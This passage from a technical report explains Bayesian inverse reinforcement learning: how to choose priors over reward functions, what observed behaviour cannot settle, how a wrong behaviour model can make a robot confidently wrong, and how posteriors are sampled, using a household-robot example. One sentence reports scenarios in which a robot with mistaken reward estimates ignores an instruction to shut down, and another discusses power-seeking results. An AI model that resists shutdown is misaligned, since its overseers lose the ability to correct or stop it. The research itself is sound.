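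### Why a flat prior is not neutral

A designer with no such knowledge might choose a flat prior. The simplest version is Ramachandran and Amir's improper prior, a constant density over an unlimited range, which has no finite total. Observed behaviour can't turn it into a proper posterior, because adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every action equally and leaves a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour unchanged. The posterior is therefore constant along an infinite line of reward functions, and its total is infinite too. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) rules out the constant prior because the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is unbounded.

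The usual remedy is a uniform prior on a cube, in which each reward lies between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior is biased towards some policies. By their standard, an uninformative prior should make every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal.

A small example shows why the cube fails. Suppose the household robot starts in the kitchen. It can stay there and cook (outcome A), or go to the laundry room and wash either clothes (B) or bedding (C). It then keeps doing the same job, and the walk has a negligible effect on its return. The rewards for A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so their six possible orderings are equally likely. A policy specifies both choices, including what the robot would do if it were in the laundry room.

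| Policy | Optimal when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and cook; would choose clothes | A > B > C | 1/6 |
| Stop and cook; would choose bedding | A > C > B | 1/6 |
| Go on and wash clothes | B is highest | 1/3 |
| Go on and wash bedding | C is highest | 1/3 |

Going on is optimal with probability 2/3 because it leads to two of the three outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli's proof uses the same layout, but going on has its own reward, so their cube has four dimensions and a volume of 16. A policy that stops gets a volume of 8/3, a sixth of the total, whereas an even split would give each policy 4.

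No prior can be uniform in every respect. If each policy had probability 1/4, cooking would be the best outcome with probability 1/2 and each kind of washing with probability 1/4, whereas the cube gives each outcome 1/3. Listing "washing" as one job instead of two would also change these figures. A designer has to decide what the prior should be uniform over, and that decision is itself prior knowledge.

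*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses the same count to prove its results on keeping options open. The proof takes any reward function under which stopping is strictly best and swaps the rewards of A and B, which makes going on strictly best. So going on is optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any given set of rewards. Here, if the three rewards differ, it is optimal for four of the six. The proof doesn't require the rewards to be independent, but whether the result predicts what a real agent will do depends on whether the rearrangements are equally likely. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is prior information that the count leaves out.

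The bias can be more extreme when rewards depend only on states, as they do in Ramachandran and Amir's model. Suppose a robot in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other. Lazzati and Metelli show that always moving is optimal only if the two rooms have equal rewards, which has probability zero. The same holds for always staying, because a robot in the worse room should leave. The two remaining policies, which go to one room and stay there, each have probability 1/2.

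Boltzmann-rational people raise a similar problem. With two actions, one state and β = 1, the reward functions that fit a given pattern of behaviour form a line across the square of possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli measure its length as 2 for a person who chooses each action half the time, and 1.31 for one who chooses one action twice as often as the other. The uniform prior therefore favours people who are close to indifferent. It also excludes anyone who takes the better action more than 88% of the time, because the rewards of the two actions can't differ by more than 2.

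Whether a prior is flat also depends on how the designer writes the reward down. Suppose the reward r is uniform between −1 and 1, and therefore negative with probability 1/2. Another designer might instead make u = exp(r) uniform between 0.37 and 2.72. Then r is negative with probability only 0.27, so each prior is flat in only one of the two descriptions. The A-B-C result holds with either prior because taking exponentials preserves the order of the rewards, but averages over reward functions differ.

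Statisticians can avoid this dependence with a *Jeffreys prior*, which they derive from the likelihood so that every description yields the same distribution. For a Boltzmann-rational owner choosing between two jobs, the Jeffreys prior over the probability that the owner chooses cooking is the same two-peaked Beta distribution that Ramachandran and Amir used for rewards. But the prior then depends on the behaviour model.

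### Priors that treat policies evenly

Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by bounding the *consequences* of a reward function rather than the rewards themselves. For a perfectly optimal expert, every reward function that makes a policy π optimal corresponds to one choice of two lists. The first gives the optimal value V(s) of each state. The second gives the loss A(s,a), which is zero or negative, from each action that π does not take. The reward function is then

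r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′) + A(s,a),

with A(s,a) = 0 for the actions that π takes. Their prior is uniform over the reward functions for which |V(s)| ≤ C₁k_π and |A(s,a)| ≤ C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the designer picks. If these are large enough, the prior covers the whole cube and extends beyond it.

The factor k_π makes the shares equal. Converting the two lists into a reward function multiplies volumes by |det(I − γT^π)|, which differs between policies. Setting k_π to this determinant raised to the power −1/S, where S is the number of states, cancels the difference. In the A-B-C case with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 for the two policies that stop and 0.1 for the two that go on, so k_π is 10 for the first pair and 3.16 for the second. Multiplying 0.01 by 10², or 0.1 by 3.16², gives 1, so all four policies get the same volume. Lazzati and Metelli construct similar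 priors for Boltzmann-rational experts and for *soft-optimal* ones, who also get a bonus for acting unpredictably.

These priors are odd as beliefs, because they depend on the environment. If the owner moved the washing machine into the kitchen, the prior over what the owner wants would change. Lazzati and Metelli accept this. They don't assume that the expert's reward comes from their prior, and they use it only to choose a reasonable average policy. They also show that a prior that is even in one environment may not be even in another. If the rewards for the three jobs really are independent draws, going on is best two times in three, as the prior over the cube implies. If the environment is also drawn at random, that prior is even over deterministic policies on average, though this fails for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal experts.

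Their prior does have a practical advantage. By the mean-reward identity, the robot needs only the average of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid*. Finding such an average usually takes lengthy random sampling, but here it has a simple formula. Write π_E(a|s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Up to changes of scale and starting point that leave the ranking of policies alone, the centroid in the states that the expert visits is:

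| Expert | Reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Soft-optimal | log π_E(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log(π_E(a\|s) / max π_E(a′\|s)) |

The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. In the running example, an owner who prefers cooking chooses it with probability 0.881. The third formula assigns 0 to cooking and ln(0.119/0.881) = −2 to washing. Dividing this difference of 2 by β = 0.2 recovers the true difference of 10.

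For an optimal expert, the estimate needs little data because the learner only has to see each state the expert visits at least once. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least a tenth of the demonstrations, 60 sufficiently long demonstrations give the exact centroid with probability at least 95%. The other two formulas require estimates of the expert's probabilities, so the amount of data grows with the square of the desired precision.

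Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a 10-by-10 grid where the expert can move in four directions or stay put. In the learner's grid the movement actions are reversed, so "left" moves it right. The resulting policies replayed the expert's actions in the visited states as far as they could, and closely resembled a policy designed to mimic the expert. This generalisation is modest, because the reward stays attached to the action even though the action now does the opposite. An expert who cared about reaching a place would want something else. Earlier researchers had found that the soft-optimal formula can mislead a learner in a new environment. The method also works only when there are few enough states to enumerate. It seems best as a fallback for a designer who has only demonstrations.

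### Units as hidden prior weight

So far, R_c and R_w have used the same scale, with 10 for the right job. Suppose the designer doubles R_w, so that washing is worth 20 and half of each job is worth 12. Every action keeps its rank under R_w, but the averages change. At p = 1/2, cooking is now worth 5 on average, half of each is worth 9 and washing is worth 10, so the robot washes instead of doing half of each. It acts as it would with the original R_w and a prior of 2/3 on washing.

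Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying the final mean reward by a constant would make no difference. The problem arises when a designer rescales one candidate before averaging. Moral philosophers face the same problem when they weigh rival ethical theories that have no common unit.

A reward's units also affect the likelihood. If β stays at 0.2, the doubled R_w implies that the owner almost never cooks, so one evening of cooking raises p from 0.5 to 0.980 instead of 0.881. The larger reward has more influence on decisions but is easier to refute. If the designer also halves β for this candidate, its predictions return to what they were, but it keeps its extra weight in decisions. Observed behaviour can't be used to distinguish this version from the original, because the likelihood depends only on β multiplied by the reward.

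The designer therefore has to put the candidates on a common scale, and every way of doing so has a drawback. Setting each candidate's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1 is easy, but one extreme outcome can shrink the differences between all the others. If R_w also assigns −90 to flooding the house, then on the new scale it gives 0.9 to cooking and 1 to washing, while R_c still gives 1 to cooking and 0 to washing. Cooking now beats washing whenever p is above 0.09, even if there is never a serious chance of a flood.

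Using the values of the best and worst *achievable* policies avoids that problem, but the robot must then solve two planning problems for every candidate, and the scale changes with the environment. Equalising the variance of rewards across outcomes is less sensitive to a single extreme, but the result depends on which outcomes the designer lists. All three methods also erase real differences in how much people care, so an owner who would mildly like the washing done counts as much as one who desperately needs dinner.

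Behaviour could provide the unit of reward. If β is the same for every candidate, a person who chooses more consistently must have more at stake. But a careless person would then look indifferent, even if the outcome mattered to them. Vuorio and colleagues note that under a model of a nearly perfect expert, tiny differences in reward explain the behaviour, while under a model of a very random one, only huge differences do. They rescale the learned rewards to a fixed range and express the penalty for exploring as a fraction of the maximum. This keeps the two parts of the prior comparable, but the designer must still choose the fraction.

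### When the true reward function is missing

All these choices assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. It may be missing because the designer set R_max too low, left out a feature, or never thought of something the owner wants.

Suppose the owner's true reward function assigns 3 to cooking, 0 to washing and 10 to doing half of each. As before, the owner does only one job each evening, so the robot never sees the third option. With β = 0.2, the owner cooks on about 65% of evenings. A typical month might have 19 evenings of cooking and 11 of washing. Each evening changes the log odds by 2, so the robot ends with log odds of 16 in favour of R_c, and the probability of R_w is about one in 9 million. The robot is therefore nearly certain of a wrong reward function, and it cooks every evening for a true reward of 3 when half of each would earn 10.

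This happens because Bayes' rule only compares candidates with each other. With enough data, the posterior typically concentrates on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the actual behaviour. Closeness is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-likelihood that a candidate loses relative to the truth. Here the loss is 0.19 per evening for R_c and 0.77 for R_w, so the posterior concentrates on R_c even though R_c predicts the behaviour badly. If R_c were true, 11 or more evenings of washing in a month would have a probability of about 1 in 2,300, but the posterior doesn't show this. In scenarios by Ryan Carey, a robot with errors of this kind ignores an instruction to shut down.

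One safeguard is to add a "none of these" hypothesis. It needs a likelihood, which could be an equal probability of cooking and washing. If its prior is 0.02 and the rest is split evenly between R_c and R_w, its probability after the same month is 0.86. If the owner had instead cooked on 26 of the 30 evenings, as R_c predicts, its probability would have fallen to almost zero.

A "none of these" hypothesis lets the robot detect the problem but doesn't specify a response, because it has no reward function. If the designer assigns it zero reward everywhere, every action's mean reward shrinks in the same proportion and the robot keeps cooking. The hypothesis changes behaviour only if the designer attaches a response to it, such as asking an open question or choosing an action that is tolerable under many reward functions. Because its likelihood is vague, the hypothesis can also lose probability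 to a bad candidate that happens to predict slightly better.

Another proposal is a *probability floor*, which keeps every candidate's probability at or above a set level. A floor keeps the robot open to reward functions that the evidence has nearly eliminated, but not to ones that the designer omitted. The main objection is that a floor can make some mistakes permanent. Suppose R_w assigns 100 to washing and has a floor of 0.1. The robot then values washing at no less than 10 and cooking at no more than 9, however often the owner cooks. It therefore washes every evening, and if R_c is true, it loses 10 each time, so its total loss grows without limit. A Bayesian learner without a floor would eventually stop making this mistake.

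A floor is harmless if it never changes the best action, but whether it does depends on the scale of the rewards. A designer could also keep the floor out of decisions and use it only to assess how bad an outcome would be under each candidate. If the designer is worried that people's wants may change, the model can include such changes directly. Suppose the owner has a 1% chance each night of switching from one job to the other. After a long run of cooking, the robot starts each evening with a probability of about 0.012 for R_w. This works much like a floor, but it follows from Bayes' rule, and the designer can check the switching rate against how often people change their minds.

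## Finding what the evidence cannot settle

Bayes' rule can separate two candidates only if they predict different behaviour. The *feasible set* consists of all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well under a given behaviour model. For any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

P(R₁|D) / P(R₂|D) = [P(D|R₁) / P(D|R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ predict the same behaviour in every situation the person meets, their likelihoods are equal for any data D, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

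Suppose the owner's oven switches itself off at ten each night, so the owner never chooses whether to leave it on overnight. We can split R_c into two versions that agree about cooking and washing but differ about this choice. Under R_on, leaving the oven on is worth 1 because the kitchen is warm in the morning. Under R_off, it is worth −30 because the owner would lie awake worrying about fire. The table uses a prior of 3:1 in favour of R_on, with R_w at 1/2 as before.

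| Evenings of cooking seen | R_on | R_off | R_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.661 | 0.220 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.246 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

The robot becomes almost certain that the owner wants cooking, but the odds on the oven stay at 3:1. The entropy of the robot's beliefs levels off at 0.81 bits.

This matters only when the robot works in a kitchen where the oven has no timer. The mean reward for leaving the oven on is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−30) = −6.75, so the robot turns it off. A robot with a prior of 99:1 calculates a mean reward of 0.69 and leaves it on, even if both robots have watched the same owner for ten years. More evidence of this kind can't reduce the uncertainty, but the owner could resolve it by answering one question about ovens.

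### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Some ambiguity would remain even if the person faced every possible choice, because some changes to a reward function do not affect behaviour. The simplest such change, adding the same constant to every reward, makes the improper flat prior unusable. However, the constant matters when the agent can end the task. If every evening is worth −1, the best plan is to stop at once, but adding 5 to each evening's reward makes it best to continue for ever.

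In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a larger family of such changes, *potential shaping*. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up these extra terms along a sequence of states, each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Q* also falls by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities don't change.

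For example, suppose the kitchen and the laundry room are two states one step apart, with potentials of 0 and 100. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 90 for entering the laundry room, subtracts 10 for each step spent there and subtracts 100 for leaving. Going there and staying adds 90 − 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0, and going there and coming straight back adds 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. The new reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour as the old one, even though it seems to describe someone who loves entering the laundry room.

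A third kind of change applies when outcomes are random. Suppose a cake rises half the time. A reward of 10 whether or not it rises has the same expected value as 20 if it rises and 0 if it doesn't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states s′. The paper proves that the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If the learner has only records of behaviour, it also cannot determine the rewards in situations that never arise, such as the oven being left on overnight.

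For soft-optimal people, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the whole feasible set:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′).

Here λ is the size of their bonus for acting unpredictably, π is the observed policy, and v is any list of numbers, one for each state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that fits the behaviour, and v lists the optimal values under that reward function, including the bonus. This freedom remains because n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, leaving n unknowns.

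A perfectly optimal person reveals even less. An optimal owner who always cooks shows only that cooking is best. A Boltzmann-rational owner with a known β also shows how much better it is, because a learner that knows how a person makes mistakes can learn from those mistakes.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

A robot doesn't need the true reward function if every function in the feasible set leads it to the same action. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this holds for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal people as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. All the functions that fit the person's policy then rank every policy in the same order. For an optimal person, the functions have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently. If the stove breaks, a robot that learned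 from an optimal cook may not know what the cook would want instead.

The guarantee fails when the robot applies the reward function in a new setting. With γ = 0.5, cooking at every step returns 20 under R_c, and washing returns 0. Under the shaped version, cooking still returns 20, but moving to the laundry room and staying there returns 90 − 10 = 80, so the best job now depends on which function the robot uses. With γ = 0.89, a potential of 100 is too small to change the choice, but a potential of 2,000 makes the laundry room worth 182, against 91 for cooking.

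A change in how the environment works has a similar effect. Suppose a new oven makes the cake rise 51% of the time instead of 50%. A reward of −5,490 for a risen cake and 5,510 for a flat one has an expected value of 10 in the old oven and −100 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues proved that S′-redistribution can give an action any expected reward wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one function loses little reward under the other. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the feasible set contains functions at distance 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

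These are worst cases over an unlimited set of reward functions, and the examples relied on absurd rewards. If the prior keeps the rewards for the cake between −20 and 20, the expected reward in the new oven must lie between 9.8 and 10.2. If the new oven makes the cake rise 90% of the time, the range is 2 to 18. So a sensible limit on rewards makes small changes in the environment fairly safe, but after a large change the range is wide, and the robot has to rely on its prior to estimate where in that range the expected reward lies.

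### What narrows the feasible set

Better evidence comes from settings where the remaining candidate reward functions predict different behaviour. A person with γ = 0.5 would cook under R_c and wash under its shaped version, so watching such a person could distinguish the two. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour for the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify it up to a constant. A known chance each evening that the task will end has the same effect as a lower γ, so the effective discount factor can be varied without changing how patient the owner is. Both methods assume that the person wants the same things in the two settings and that the behaviour model is right in each.

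Another source of evidence is comparisons, which Skalse and colleagues model as a person choosing between two short sequences of events, with Boltzmann noise in the choices. With unlimited data, comparisons of all possible sequences determine every reward except those for impossible transitions. The learner can now detect potential shaping, because a one-step sequence ends before the potentials can cancel. If the person compares only complete sequences from the same starting state, the potentials cancel again and the learner can't detect the shaping.

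If an owner always ranks cooking above doing half of each job, and half of each above washing, the robot learns only the order. The three could be worth 10, 6 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. The difference matters when the robot must choose between doing half of each job and using a stove that works half the time, which is worth 5 on average. Noise helps here too, because the owner's error rate would reveal the sizes of the gaps. Combining two sources narrows the feasible set if each rules out reward functions that the other allows, but Skalse and colleagues found that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment.

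A designer can also add assumptions. Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices usually fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains this method, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its reward is set by the cost of a new one. The log choice probabilities give the difference in value between each action and the anchor. The anchor's known reward then determines the value of each state, and the remaining rewards follow.

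Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. But it is a substantive assumption if the robot will work elsewhere. Suppose the designer sets the reward for resting to 0 in both rooms, but the owner hates the noise in the laundry room, so resting there is worth −10 a step. With γ = 0.9, the method compensates by assigning −90 to entering the room. The true and inferred rewards then both give a return of −90 for going in and resting for ever. If γ changes to 0.5, the true return becomes −10, but the inferred return is still −90.

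Adversarial IRL is designed to learn the split between reward and potential instead of assuming it. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities, which counting actions would also supply. Separating g from h also requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, and that the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states.

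### When the person's rationality is also unknown

All these results take the behaviour model as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it must also work out the person's rationality. They describe a person by a pair (p,R), where the *planner* p turns the reward function R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. They assume the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't arisen.

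"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. So even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot, by itself, rule out any reward function.

In the household example, a sensible owner with R_c and a perverse owner with R_w act identically. If the perverse owner has β = −0.2, and so tends to pick the worse action, each of them cooks with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881. Suppose the robot's prior gives each reward function probability 1/2 and, independently, gives probability 0.1 to the owner being perverse. After a long run in which the owner cooks on 88% of evenings, only these two explanations remain plausible, and their odds are still 9:1. The robot's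 probability for R_c can therefore approach 0.9 but not exceed it. If the prior probability of perversity were 1/2, the robot would learn nothing about the reward function.

The theorem also limits what a cautious robot can guarantee. The *regret* of a policy π under R is how far its value falls short of the best available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which states that for every policy π,

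max_R Reg(π,R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′,R).

The term on the right is the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. If the robot can only cook or wash, and each job may be worth anything from 0 to 10, that worst regret is 10. Choosing by coin toss lowers the robot's worst-case regret to 5, and the bound shows that no policy can do better. The bound also shows that a good prior cannot come from observed behaviour alone. A robot that has a good prior may still do well, because the bound takes the worst case over every conceivable reward function.

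### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that this result holds even when the learner prefers simple explanations, which usually undermines results of this kind. They list pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy π equally well, but that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the owner |
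|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows π | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, otherwise 0 | Wants exactly what they do, slips included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, otherwise 0 | Always does what they like least |

The second reward function is the same as the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derived for an optimal expert. It is a reasonable basis for copying an expert, but it leaves no room for error as an account of what someone wants.

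The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits π, a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair in the table consists of π and a short wrapper, so it can't be much more complex than π. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

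A realistic pair probably needs more bits than a degenerate one because it must also distinguish the person's preferences from their mistakes. If it needs 1,000 more bits, a simplicity prior makes the realistic pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely, and no observed behaviour can change that ratio.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave this last part as a conjecture and give three arguments for it. First, describing a bias takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers shifted what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, so a realistic pair must encode many choices that π doesn't determine. Third, centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple rule for making the division. These arguments don't prove the conjecture,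 but it seems likely.

For any realistic pair (p,R) there is also a reversed pair, with reward function −R and a planner that negates its input before applying p. The two extra minus signs add only a few bits. Under a simplicity prior, a few bits can shift the odds considerably, but the theorem limits only the size of the difference and doesn't determine which pair is shorter. Simplicity could therefore favour the true pair by a useful margin, or it could favour the reversed pair, which would be shorter in some programming languages.

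Other definitions of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it could still allow a mixed pair in which the owner is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

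### What the replies add

People routinely judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A single assumption of this kind can greatly reduce the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the designer tells the robot that the owner dislikes burns, and that avoiding a hot pan is worth 10 more than touching it. Each time the owner avoids the pan, the odds against a perverse owner rise by a factor of 7.4. After three such events, the limit on the robot's probability for R_c rises from 0.9 to 0.9997. This also assumes that the same planner governs pans and housework. Without this assumption, an owner who is sensible about pans and perverse about housework would still fit everything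 the robot has seen.

A prior that favours competent planners also makes perverse owners unlikely. But on its own it favours the second pair in the table, in which the owner never makes a mistake. If the owner burns dinner every Tuesday, the robot concludes that they like burnt dinners on Tuesdays. The designer therefore has to add a prior over reward functions that makes such a preference unlikely, and the balance between the two priors determines how much of the owner's behaviour the robot treats as error. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one method as promising, which is to start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit a biased person. Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues reported significant practical difficulties when they tested learned planners in 2019.

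The remaining reply is to look for evidence other than behaviour. Asking the owner isn't enough by itself, because answers are also behaviour, and a perverse owner might answer perversely. A robot that treats the answers as honest makes another normative assumption, though a very plausible one.

How a person reaches a decision may reveal more than the decision alone. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She wants the money if she calls because she calculates from the cards that her chances are good, but she wants Bob to win if she calls because his confidence makes her think she will probably lose. Her reasoning can therefore distinguish two explanations that fit her action equally well, but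 only if the observer knows which part of it represents "my chance of winning". A variable's name might suggest this in a computer program, but in a brain the observer would have to establish it by other means, which requires further assumptions.

### Confident and wrong

Most designers avoid these ambiguities by fixing a simple behaviour model. If the model is wrong, the posterior can rule out the true reward function even if the prior included it. Suppose the owner wants washing done, so R_w is true, but keeps putting it off and cooks on 21 evenings out of 30. The robot assumes a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 0.2. Its log odds for R_c rise by 2 × (21 − 9) = 24, which leaves R_w with a probability of about one in 26 billion.

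Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors in the standard models are harmless. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational will find the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The owner who puts off washing does not meet this condition. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β. With a β twice the true value, it would infer a gap of 5 between the jobs instead of 10, which preserves their order but makes asking the owner a question seem less worthwhile. If the learner instead assumes the person is perfectly optimal, no error is harmless.

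None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. The reason is the same as for new environments. Owners with R_c and with its shaped version behave identically at γ = 0.9, so a robot that assumes γ = 0.89 must reach the same conclusion about both, even though different jobs can be best under the two functions at 0.89. As before, tiny errors do serious damage only when the rewards are extreme. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can mislead the learner badly, but they note that the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behaviour model caused large errors that shrank as the model improved.

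The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a timer turns the oven off each night without the owner making any choice, but the robot doesn't know about the timer and assumes that the owner chose to turn the oven off. That choice has a probability of 0.45 under R_on and 0.998 under R_off, so ten nights raise the robot's probability for R_off from 0.25 to 0.999.

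A more flexible model reduces this risk but brings back the ambiguity. The designer could add a hypothesis in which an owner with R_w puts off washing and cooks on 70% of evenings. But an unreliable owner with R_c and β = 0.085 also cooks on 70% of evenings. No record of dinners can distinguish these two owners, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. A narrower model would let the robot learn faster, but at the risk of confident mistakes. To tell the two owners apart, the robot needs evidence on which the hypotheses make different predictions, such as what the owner does when the washing takes no effort.

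### Whether people have a reward function at all

So far, this report has assumed that the owner has a true reward function, whether or not the robot can find it. Spizzirri (2026) rejects this assumption in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure ranks them. A reward function makes any two outcomes comparable. If Berlin is right, no reward function can fully represent what people value, and a prior over reward functions assigns probabilities to the wrong kind of object. Spizzirri adds that assuming a utility function is itself a value judgement, even if the function is then estimated from data.

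Spreading probability over many reward functions doesn't answer this. A prior of 1/2 on R_c and 1/2 on R_w represents ignorance about which is right, and evidence is supposed to resolve it. But if the owner values dinner and clean clothes in incomparable ways, there is no fact about which is right for the robot to discover. When the robot acts, it averages the candidates, so its probabilities serve as weights between the two values, even though the owner never supplied any weights.

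Indifference and incomparability can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an owner cooks on half of all evenings, and better ingredients then make cooking worth 1 more. A Boltzmann-rational owner who had been indifferent between the two jobs would now cook on 55% of evenings. An owner who finds the jobs incomparable might not change, since a slightly better dinner is still not comparable with clean clothes. A robot restricted to reward functions would conclude that the ingredients didn't matter to this owner.

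How serious this problem is depends on the task and on whether Berlin is right, which philosophers dispute. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision, and directs the objection mainly at autonomous systems whose objectives stop being revised. Spizzirri also considers keeping several objectives and leaving some options unranked. This represents plural values better, but the agent must still pick one option, which it can do only by weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily or referring the decision to a person. People face the same problem when their own values conflict, so it doesn't show that reward functions are useless as approximations. But it means that a robot could become certain which reward function in its candidate set is best and still be wrong to treat every remaining conflict as settled.

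## Computing the posterior and checking it

To apply Bayes' rule to two candidates, the household robot needs only two likelihoods and a division. Most candidate sets are far too large for this. With 20 states and ten possible rewards in each, there are 10²⁰ reward functions, and making the posterior probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over all of them. Each likelihood also takes a lot of computation, because it depends on Q*, the expected return of an action if the person acts optimally afterwards. The robot therefore has to solve a planning problem for each candidate. In complex environments, solving one can take hours of reinforcement learning, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner would have to do this thousands of times.

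### Sampling reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir avoided computing the total by using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that moves at random from one reward function to another. The rule for accepting moves makes the method visit each reward function in proportion to that function's posterior probability, so the average over the visits estimates the mean reward. The rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which the total cancels.

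For example, after one evening of cooking, R_c has probability 0.881 and R_w has 0.119. A sampler at R_w always accepts a move to R_c. At R_c, it accepts a move to R_w with probability 0.119/0.881 = 0.135. Moves in the two directions balance when the sampler spends 1/1.135 = 0.881 of its time at R_c, which matches the posterior probability of R_c.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of possible reward functions:

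1. Start at a random point on the grid and compute the optimal policy there.
2. Pick a neighbouring point at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under the new rewards, assuming that the policy stays the same.
4. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, improve the policy, starting from the old one.
5. Move to the new point with probability 1 or the ratio of the posteriors, whichever is smaller. Then return to step 2.

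Neighbouring reward functions usually have similar optimal policies, so step 4 takes much less computation than planning from scratch. To check the samples, Ramachandran and Amir generated many reward functions for a 16-state problem and kept those that led the expert to the same behaviour. The sampled rewards were very close to the ones they kept.

They also proved that under a uniform prior the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states N, provided that R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because the designer can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But with the same β, smaller rewards also make the evidence weaker. Under the proof's conditions, the evidence can't favour one reward function over another by more than a fixed factor, so the guarantee doesn't cover demonstrations that provide stronger evidence than that.

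### Starting from action values

Planning turns rewards into Q-values, which is slow, but the reverse calculation takes one step. By the Bellman equation,

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′).

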